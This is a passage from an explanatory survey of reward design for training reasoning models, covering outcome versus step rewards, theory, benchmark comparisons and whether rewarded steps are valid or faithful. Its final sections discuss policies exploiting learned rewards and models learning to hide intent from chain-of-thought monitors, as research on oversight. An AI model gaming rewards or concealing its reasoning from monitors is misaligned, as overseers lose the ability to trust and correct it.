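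DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models here, whether they score steps or whole responses, because policies exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. The company had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. DeepSeek also gave up on a tree search over tokens, partly because the value model guiding the search was difficult to train.

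Some of these objections apply only to certain kinds of finer reward. A PRM trained on correctness labels needs well-defined steps and someone to judge them, but a method that splits the reasoning at uncertain tokens and estimates values with rollouts needs neither. If an answer checker grades the rollouts, the policy also has no learned scorer to exploit. The main problem with rollouts is the compute needed for the extra sampling.

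DeepSeek explained why it dropped PRMs but didn't publish a measured comparison. Its results show that outcome rewards can train a strong reasoner, but not that step rewards would have trained a worse one.

A policy can also exploit learned rewards for whole responses. The final DeepSeek-R1 model also had to be helpful and harmless, which no program can check, so DeepSeek used reward models for general questions. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek applied these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the policy could begin to exploit them if it trained on them for longer.

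### What is known about laboratory practice

DeepSeek's account covers one company's methods as of January 2025. It doesn't establish what DeepSeek or its competitors use in late 2026.

Zhang cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as models that showed what outcome rewards can do. For o1 this is an inference, because OpenAI has not published a description of o1's rewards comparable to DeepSeek's for R1. OpenAI released PRM800K and the Qwen team released strong PRMs, but a laboratory can publish a method without using it to train its main models. A model's high scores are therefore not evidence for either kind of reward if its training method is undisclosed.

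### Can outcomes teach as much as step rewards?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome-based training needs only moderately more data than training with a score for every step, even though one number per response seems to contain much less information.

They start with a fixed collection of N solutions, all written by an old policy. Each solution has H steps and a label R, the sum of step rewards that the trainer can't see. From a set of M candidate reward functions, the trainer picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the labels:

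r̂ = the function r that minimizes Σ (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H − R)²

The outer sum runs over the N solutions. The trainer can then use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and apply any algorithm designed for step-level data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every new policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / N)

J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and J_r̂(π) is its expected reward according to r̂. C measures how well the old solutions cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the new policy's probability of reaching that state and taking that action divided by the old policy's probability of doing the same.

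It may seem that r̂ could fit the totals while giving badly wrong scores to individual steps. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, and two endings, X and Y, can follow from it. If r̂ gets the total right for all four combinations, its errors must satisfy

e_A + e_X = 0, e_A + e_Y = 0, e_B + e_X = 0, e_B + e_Y = 0

So A and B have the same error, and X and Y both have the opposite one. The individual scores may be wrong, but the errors cancel in every solution a policy could build from these parts, so they can't make a worse policy look better.

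This argument requires different openings to lead to the same state, which can't happen in a chain of thought because the state is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion of DPO. When actions are tokens added to a text, C essentially becomes a ratio for whole responses, which can be exponentially larger, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of training that reasoning models receive. For example, if a new policy makes each of 100 successive choices 10% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio for the complete text is 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

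The theorem also requires the hidden step rewards to add up to the outcome. Advantages do this up to a constant, but correctness labels don't, since the pens response has two correct steps and an outcome of 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to comparisons between answer checking and human step labels like those in PRM800K.

Even when the conditions hold, long solutions can require much more data. To keep the error bound the same, N has to grow with H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 could take up to 1,000 times as many solutions, though the real increase may be much smaller. The true reward function must also be among the M candidates.

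The theorem also leaves out optimization, covering the error in the learned rewards but assuming an algorithm that can turn them into a good policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. Finer rewards could therefore still help in practice, because algorithms have limitations such as GRPO's equal credit for every token.

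For settings where rollouts are available, Jia and colleagues also proved that a trainer can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best. They constructed a case where using values instead makes the policy that scores best on the step rewards fall short of the true best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

### When the policy has to explore

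The theorem uses a fixed collection of solutions, but a policy in reinforcement learning has to find good solutions by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to this case, with both a positive and a negative result.

The positive result is an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. The number of attempts it needs grows with H³ and with coverability, a measure of how widely the possible policies vary in behaviour. In each round, the algorithm chooses reward and value estimates that fit past outcomes while making the estimated value at the start of the problem as high as possible. It then tries the best policy under those estimates.

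The rewards and values have to be estimated together. Chen and colleagues show that first fitting a reward model to past outcomes, then exploring with it, can leave the policy stuck making attempts that provide no useful information. In the worst case, this method never learns a good policy.

The negative result uses a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. With only outcome rewards, any method needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, whereas known methods with step rewards get within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² attempts. Finer rewards can therefore make exploration far more efficient, even with only two steps. However, the problem was constructed for the proof, and it is unclear how often real reasoning problems have this structure.

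### Where one reward per answer falls short

The practical case for finer rewards is strongest when a policy almost never succeeds, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every response in a group fails. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024. For a problem with that success rate, a group of 16 responses has about a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer, compared with 1.6% for a problem with a 0.1% success rate. Outcome rewards probably worked for DeepSeek in part because its base model could already solve some training problems.

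When every response fails, a step reward can still favour the ones that got further. But the policy's own rollouts are little help in estimating that reward, since they nearly always fail too. The estimate has to come from another source, such as human labels, a judge or a stronger policy.

Training on outcomes alone can also make a model worse. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tests models on logic problems, including abductive ones, in which the model has to infer an explanation for what it is told. The reward combines a score for the final answer with a score for how well the reasoning matches a reference. The researchers varied the weight of the reasoning score from 0 to 1 while keeping the total training budget about the same. With a weight of 0, the models did worse on abductive problems than before reinforcement learning, with both training mixtures tested. A weight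 of 0.2 was enough to restore their performance.

These step rewards came from reference reasoning, which is much more reliable than a PRM's judgement. The paper's main results also count an answer as correct only if its reasoning passes a check. If the comparison of weights used the same measure, it would favour models that had been rewarded for their reasoning.

When a task has no checkable answer, the single reward for the whole response is learned, so it lacks the main advantage of answer checking. Grad2Reward's results on medical conversations suggest that dividing a judge's score among the tokens can help on these tasks. But the judge can still be wrong, and DeepSeek's experience with preference rewards shows that policies can exploit judgements of whole responses too.

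A single reward for the final answer can work even when responses are long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from responses of up to 65,536 tokens using only equal credit for every token. Equal credit becomes less precise as responses grow, but much of the imprecision can average out over millions of samples. Finer credit may help more when the training budget is smaller.

Experiments with agents provide some evidence that giving every action equal credit can fail. Zhang describes a project called RAGEN, in which agents trained with GRPO began repeating the same actions, such as calling one tool again and again with the same inputs. According to Zhang, this happened because a single reward for the whole attempt can't distinguish useful exploration from repetition. To address this, RAGEN gave less weight to actions whose credit was uncertain.

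### Comparisons that start from the same model

The table below collects results from earlier experiments in which both policies started from the same model. The first gain comes from training with one reward per response, and the second is how much more the finer method gained. All figures are percentage points except Grad2Reward's, which are points on HealthBench.

| Method | Model size | Test | Gain from one reward | Further gain | What the finer method added |
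|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 7B | Seven mathematics and coding tests | +8.1 | +4.1 | A second model, trained throughout |
| PURE, with some answer checks | 7B | Five mathematics tests | +5.2 | +3.8 | A PRM trained on human labels |
| SAPO | 7B | Six visual reasoning tests | +8.1 | +0.9 | A value network |
| RREDCoT | 4B | AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 | +16.8 | +2.5 | Reference solutions and 1.5–2 times the compute |
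| Grad2Reward | 1.5B | HealthBench | +7.3 | +5.0 | A gradient pass through the judge |
| SRPO | 14B | New olympiad problems | −1.0 | +0.5 | Restarts from suspected mistakes, with equal rollouts |

In the first five rows, the single reward produced more than half of the total improvement. The further gains from finer rewards are all positive, but some are very small. For example, RREDCoT's 2.5-point gain amounts to about two problems out of 90.

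Finer rewards made little or no difference in other comparisons, including Clip and Delta on MATH, PURE's smallest model trained on PRM scores alone, and SPO on AIME 2024 with the longer token limits.

None of the policies in the table has more than 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the gains persist in models above 30 billion, let alone in one as large as DeepSeek-V3-Base. A larger model might need less help with credit assignment because it makes fewer simple mistakes, or it might benefit more because it attempts longer problems.

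Few methods have been tested independently, and the first results may be optimistic. When Wu and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO on a different set of benchmarks, PRIME's average lead was 2.5 points instead of 4.1. Most of the advantage of PQM's ranking loss over classification also disappeared when another team retrained the scorers.

Several recent papers combine finer rewards with a reward for the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the main problem as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, warns that step feedback can make training unstable and reasoning too long unless something also constrains the whole response.

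### Is the extra compute counted?

Finer rewards take extra compute, which a trainer could instead use to sample more responses with ordinary GRPO. A fair comparison would let the baseline use that compute for extra responses.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to testing this. Its method, PROGRS, uses scores from a process reward model (PRM) to compare responses when their outcomes provide little information. With eight responses per prompt, PROGRS generally matched or beat the baseline, a GRPO variant called DAPO, with 16.

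However, this comparison does not fully count the compute used by the PRM, which runs at every reasoning step. Suppose each response has 20 steps of 100 tokens. Sixteen DAPO responses then require generating 32,000 tokens, while eight PROGRS responses require 16,000. If the PRM processes the solution from the beginning at every step, it also processes 168,000 tokens. Processing existing tokens is much faster than generating new ones because a model can process many at once, and storing earlier results would avoid most of the repeated processing. But the saving in total compute could be much smaller than half, or disappear.

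VinePPO did save total training time over PPO despite its extra rollouts, but on much shorter responses than those of current reasoning models.

Reducing the work in one part of training may also leave other parts unchanged. Zhang gives the example of CARL, a method for agents that updates only the actions where the policy was most uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, but it didn't necessarily need 72% fewer attempts at the task.

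Researchers don't yet know whether a fixed budget is better spent on more responses or on more precise credit. Zhang's survey of papers up to July 2026 found no systematic answer. Zhang conjectures that more responses will work better for short reasoning tasks and that finer credit will become worthwhile for long tasks, especially those of agents.

### What the papers report

Zhang also checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Fifteen were about reasoning, and the rest were about agents or groups of agents.

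| What Zhang looked for | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparable baseline with one reward per response or attempt | 40 |
| A test isolating the new credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| A figure for the cost of the credit method | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers have a suitable baseline, but fewer than half fully match its model, data and budget, and another 21 match them only partly. The papers are not a random sample, so these proportions may differ elsewhere in the field.

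Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training runs. Seven of the 42 papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures the randomness in a finished model's answers but not the variation between training runs. A second run with the same settings can produce a noticeably different model, as SRPO's physics results showed.

The limited number of test problems adds further uncertainty. If a model solves half of a 500-problem test, the standard error of its score is 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 3.2 points if their errors are independent. Testing both on the same problems usually reduces this error, as does averaging over several benchmarks. Even so, a single-run lead of three points on one test is weak evidence that a method is better.

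### Why gains from different papers can't be ranked

Grad2Reward and RREDCoT used different models, tasks and sources of reward, so the table of gains doesn't show that Grad2Reward is twice as good. Pan and colleagues point out that the training algorithm, the data, the quality of value estimates and the way responses are sampled all affect the measured benefit of a reward.

The strength of the baseline matters just as much. For example, adding SPO's probability mask to ordinary GRPO removed most of SPO's lead on GSM8K.

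Limits on response length can have a similar effect. SPO's large lead on MATH500 almost disappeared when responses could be longer, so which result matters depends on whether the trainer wants shorter solutions or more problems solved.

Zhang therefore declined to rank the methods and removed an earlier list of reported gains from the survey. A valid ranking would need the same starting model, data, optimizer, budget, tasks and answer checker for every method, with only the credit assignment changed. It would also need enough repeated runs to measure how much results vary from run to run.

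## Do rewarded steps make the reasoning sound?

Most of the comparisons so far count right answers. But a right answer doesn't guarantee that the written solution is valid, meaning that every step is true or follows from the text before it. A valid solution may still be unfaithful, meaning that the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a model answers the pens question like this:

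1. 12 pens make 4 packs.
2. 4 packs cost $9.
3. With the notebook, 9 + 5 = 13.
4. After the discount, the total is $11.70.

The error in step 2 adds a dollar and the error in step 3 removes one, so the final answer is right and the outcome reward is 1. GRPO therefore gives the two wrong numbers the same credit as the correct steps.

| Response | Right answer? | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
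| Four correct steps, calculated as written | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two errors that cancel, calculated as written | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four correct steps, written after the model recalled the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| "8 + 5 = 12" and $10.80, calculated as written | No | No | Yes |

An outcome reward separates only the last row from the others. A perfect judge of correctness would also catch the second row, but the first and third rows contain the same text, so no judge that only reads the text could tell them apart. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of a language model's reasoning happens in its internal computations, which the written steps need not represent.

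### Right answers with wrong steps in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and step supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People measured it by checking the steps of 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

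Some models first learned to imitate human-written solutions, which supervises every step. Others started from a prompt with five worked examples. Most then went through several rounds in which the model wrote many solutions, a rule selected some of them, and the model trained on the selection. The researchers compared three rules:

- Answer checking kept solutions with the right final answer.
- A reward model trained on final answers picked the best of 96 complete solutions.
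- A PRM trained on human labels picked the best of 96 candidates for each step.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then answer checking | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
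| Human solutions, then answer checking | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Prompt, then answer checking | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Prompt, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The models in the first two rows reached the right answer about equally often, but the one trained by answer checking made more reasoning errors. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If we count only errors that both raters marked, the trace error rate was 7.9% for the model trained by answer checking and 4.8% for the other. If we count errors that either rater marked, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

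Some of these errors were in the wording rather than the arithmetic. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the correct two-day total.

The low trace errors near the bottom of the table did not require step labels. The outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They also warn that this agreement with human labels may depend on the subject, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to a right answer. That claim about mathematics holds less well for harder problems, since the ProcessBench annotators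 found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers.

Models that had imitated human solutions also benefited more from being allowed to decline to answer. Leaving out the 30% of answers the reward model was least confident in cut final-answer error fivefold for these models, and threefold for the model that started from a prompt and was trained by checking its answers. Sounder steps may have helped the reward model identify correct answers, although the researchers say this needs more investigation.

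### Problems with one correct sequence

People are slow at checking steps, so *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two tasks where a program can check a sequence as well as the final number. One is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, it is 335, 452, 606, so the correct number is its length, 3, and the correct sequence is its positions in the list, 3, 4 and 5. The other task is to schedule as many activities as possible without overlaps. Each problem has only one best sequence, so a model that gives the right number with the wrong sequence has not solved it.

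Alam and Rastogi trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with several rewards. The table shows how often the model's most common answer among 256 samples was correct on the scheduling task.

| Reward | Right number (%) | Right sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24 | 0.4 |
| Right number | 68 | 34 |
| Exact sequence | 74 | 72 |
| Partial credit for a correct start to the sequence | 75 | 71 |

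When the reward checked only the number, the model got the number right twice as often as the sequence. Checking the sequence made the two rates nearly equal. This reward still checks the output rather than the reasoning, but it is less likely to reward a right answer reached by a wrong method.

On the subsequence task, the number-only reward led the model to stop writing out its reasoning within a few updates and give only short answers. A small bonus for correct formatting preserved the reasoning, but the sequences were still poor. Rewarding the sequence raised sequence accuracy from about 8% to 40–42%.

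Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding one step of a correct method. The standard way to solve the scheduling problem begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, so they rewarded the model only for sorting correctly. Accuracy fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. Adding rewards for the number and the sequence restored accuracy, but the model did not sort the test problems any better.

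The sorted lists also provide some evidence about faithfulness. The models trained on sequences often began by writing a sorted list, but the list was exactly right only about 2% of the time, far less often than the final schedules were. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step doesn't reliably determine the schedule. But a partly sorted list could still help, and on average about half of each list was in the right order.

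Their other evidence for shortcuts is weaker. On the subsequence task, simple features of the input, such as how often the values rise, predicted the trained models' answers well but not the untrained model's. But some of these features come from algorithms for solving the problem, so they would also predict the answers of a model that reasoned correctly.

### Rewarding a valid proof

A proof often has no final number to check, so the reward has to depend on the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a verifier, which lists a proof's problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

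Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves a loophole, because the verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while listing errors that aren't there. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of its scores. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they are not independent evidence.

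The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (meta-verifier's rating of its assessment)

The accuracy term uses the same formula as the verifier's reward. The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives its top rating, 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
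| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy thus earns more reward for reporting a flaw in its proof, and still more for fixing the flaw before submitting the proof. Before this training, the policy tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes.

This reward scores the validity of the reasoning, but it doesn't assign credit to particular steps because Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO. A trainer can decide independently whether to score the reasoning and whether to divide credit among steps.

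As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, then used the meta-verifier to check any reported errors. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that score, and a 1 if no analysis found a real error. They sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

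The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own verifier. However, the model used a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

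The results show that a learned judge of proofs can support training at a high level, but not how much the judge contributed, because the experiments don't include the same model trained only on final answers. On a separate set of 91 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier did the grading, which could favour a model trained to satisfy it.

### Scoring the quality of reasoning

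The Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) scores a chain of thought without checking individual steps or the final answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, combine three scores:

- Confidence is the average log probability of the reasoning tokens plus the total log probability of the answer tokens.
- Relevance measures how well the reasoning fits the question, any documents supplied and the answer.
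- Coherence is a 70-billion-parameter reward model's score for the logic and writing.

They normalize each score within a group of responses and add them with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. To test the scores, they had three models answer questions from RewardBench 2, a set of preference judgements, and used each score to select a response. The table shows how often the selected response had the right answer.

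| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | R1-distilled Llama-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2 | 63.5 | 84.9 |
| Confidence | 65.4 | 63.1 | 83.2 |
| Relevance | 72.3 | 66.8 | 85.1 |
| Coherence | 78.6 | 76.4 | 85.5 |
| All three, weighted | 78.6 | 76.2 | 85.7 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from coherence, so the result may reflect the large reward model more than the three dimensions. Confidence alone did worse than random selection with every model.

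Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train models to prefer the responses with the highest DRM scores over those with the lowest. For the Llama model, they report gains of 8.8 points on MATH500, 8.7 on a question-answering test and 7.1 on predicting what code does. Training on pairs chosen by DRM score also worked better than training on random pairs of right and wrong answers. These results measure whether the answers are right, and Wang and colleagues cite case studies as evidence for the quality of the reasoning itself. A solution with two errors that cancel out could still be confident, relevant and well written.

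### The dispute over grading a chain of thought

DRM and most PRMs assign rewards based on the content of the chain of thought. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a model easier or harder to oversee.

Uesato and colleagues give two arguments for step rewards. First, people can only approve steps they understand, so training on their judgements favours methods that people can check. Outcome rewards may instead favour strategies that work but are hard to follow. Second, step rewards can remove a reason to manipulate the people giving feedback. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could gain by making the user easier to please. If people judge each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for making the user easier to please later.

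That last argument holds only if a step's reward doesn't depend on later events. A human judging a single step can give such a reward, but a reward from rollouts measures the chance of a good outcome, which depends on what happens later. Adding later rewards to a step's credit creates the same dependence, even if people judged every step. Uesato and colleagues present these safety benefits as arguments that experiments had yet to test.

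The opposing case is that rewarding the chain of thought can make it less useful for monitoring, because the model can learn to write what the grader likes and leave out what a monitor needs to see. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that developers can watch a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. It describes this monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

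The third row of the first table is a small example of the conflict. A model that recalls the answer to the pens problem could write "I remember this one: $11.70", which would tell a monitor how it got the answer. A PRM would probably prefer four tidy steps. Training on the PRM's score would then produce an explanation that is better for a student but gives the monitor worse evidence of how the model got the answer.

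In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

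Such a rule can be hard to follow in practice. OpenAI had already discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had added. Anthropic made similar mistakes more than once, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. These accidents are weak evidence about the effects of a PRM that scores every step throughout training, because such a PRM could put much more pressure on the text.

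### Do rollouts avoid the problem?

With the rollout methods described earlier, such as VinePPO, a program checks only the final answers. No grader scores the reasoning, so the policy can't get credit for how a step reads. If a plan to cheat raises the chance of passing the final check, the policy gets credit for the plan whether or not it states it openly. Rollouts therefore avoid the direct objection and are compatible with OpenAI's guideline.

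A PRM trained on rollout labels doesn't have this protection, because it computes rewards from the text. Implicit rewards lack it for the same reason, even though their training labels come only from final answers.

Rollouts also don't make the reasoning valid. The values below are invented for the solution with two cancelling errors.

| Step | Correct? | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
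| 1. 4 packs | Yes | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. $9 | No | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3. 9 + 5 = 13 | No | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| 4. $11.70 | Yes | 1 | +0.1 |

Rollouts give the second error the largest reward in the solution because it brings the total back to the right number, even though any competent judge of correctness would reject that step. Training may not teach the model to repeat this error, because the same false sum would usually lead to a wrong answer in other problems.

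The text may also become less useful to readers even when no grader reads it. Rollouts measure how much a step helps the policy, so shorthand that only the policy can use would earn as much reward as a clear explanation. Alam and Rastogi's subsequence experiment shows that rewarding only the answer can lead a model to stop writing its reasoning.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning in general makes a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that it can increase a model's control over what it writes there, one of two indirect signs that monitoring may become harder. The other sign, better reasoning without writing anything down, came with better base models and some changes in architecture. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents easier monitoring as a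 by-product of training on checked answers.

A trainer who wants both a valid solution and an ungraded chain of thought could ask the model for a separate written solution and grade only that. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes close to this. Its reward formula covers the proof and the self-assessment but has no term for any reasoning before them. Training on the solution may still change the chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both.
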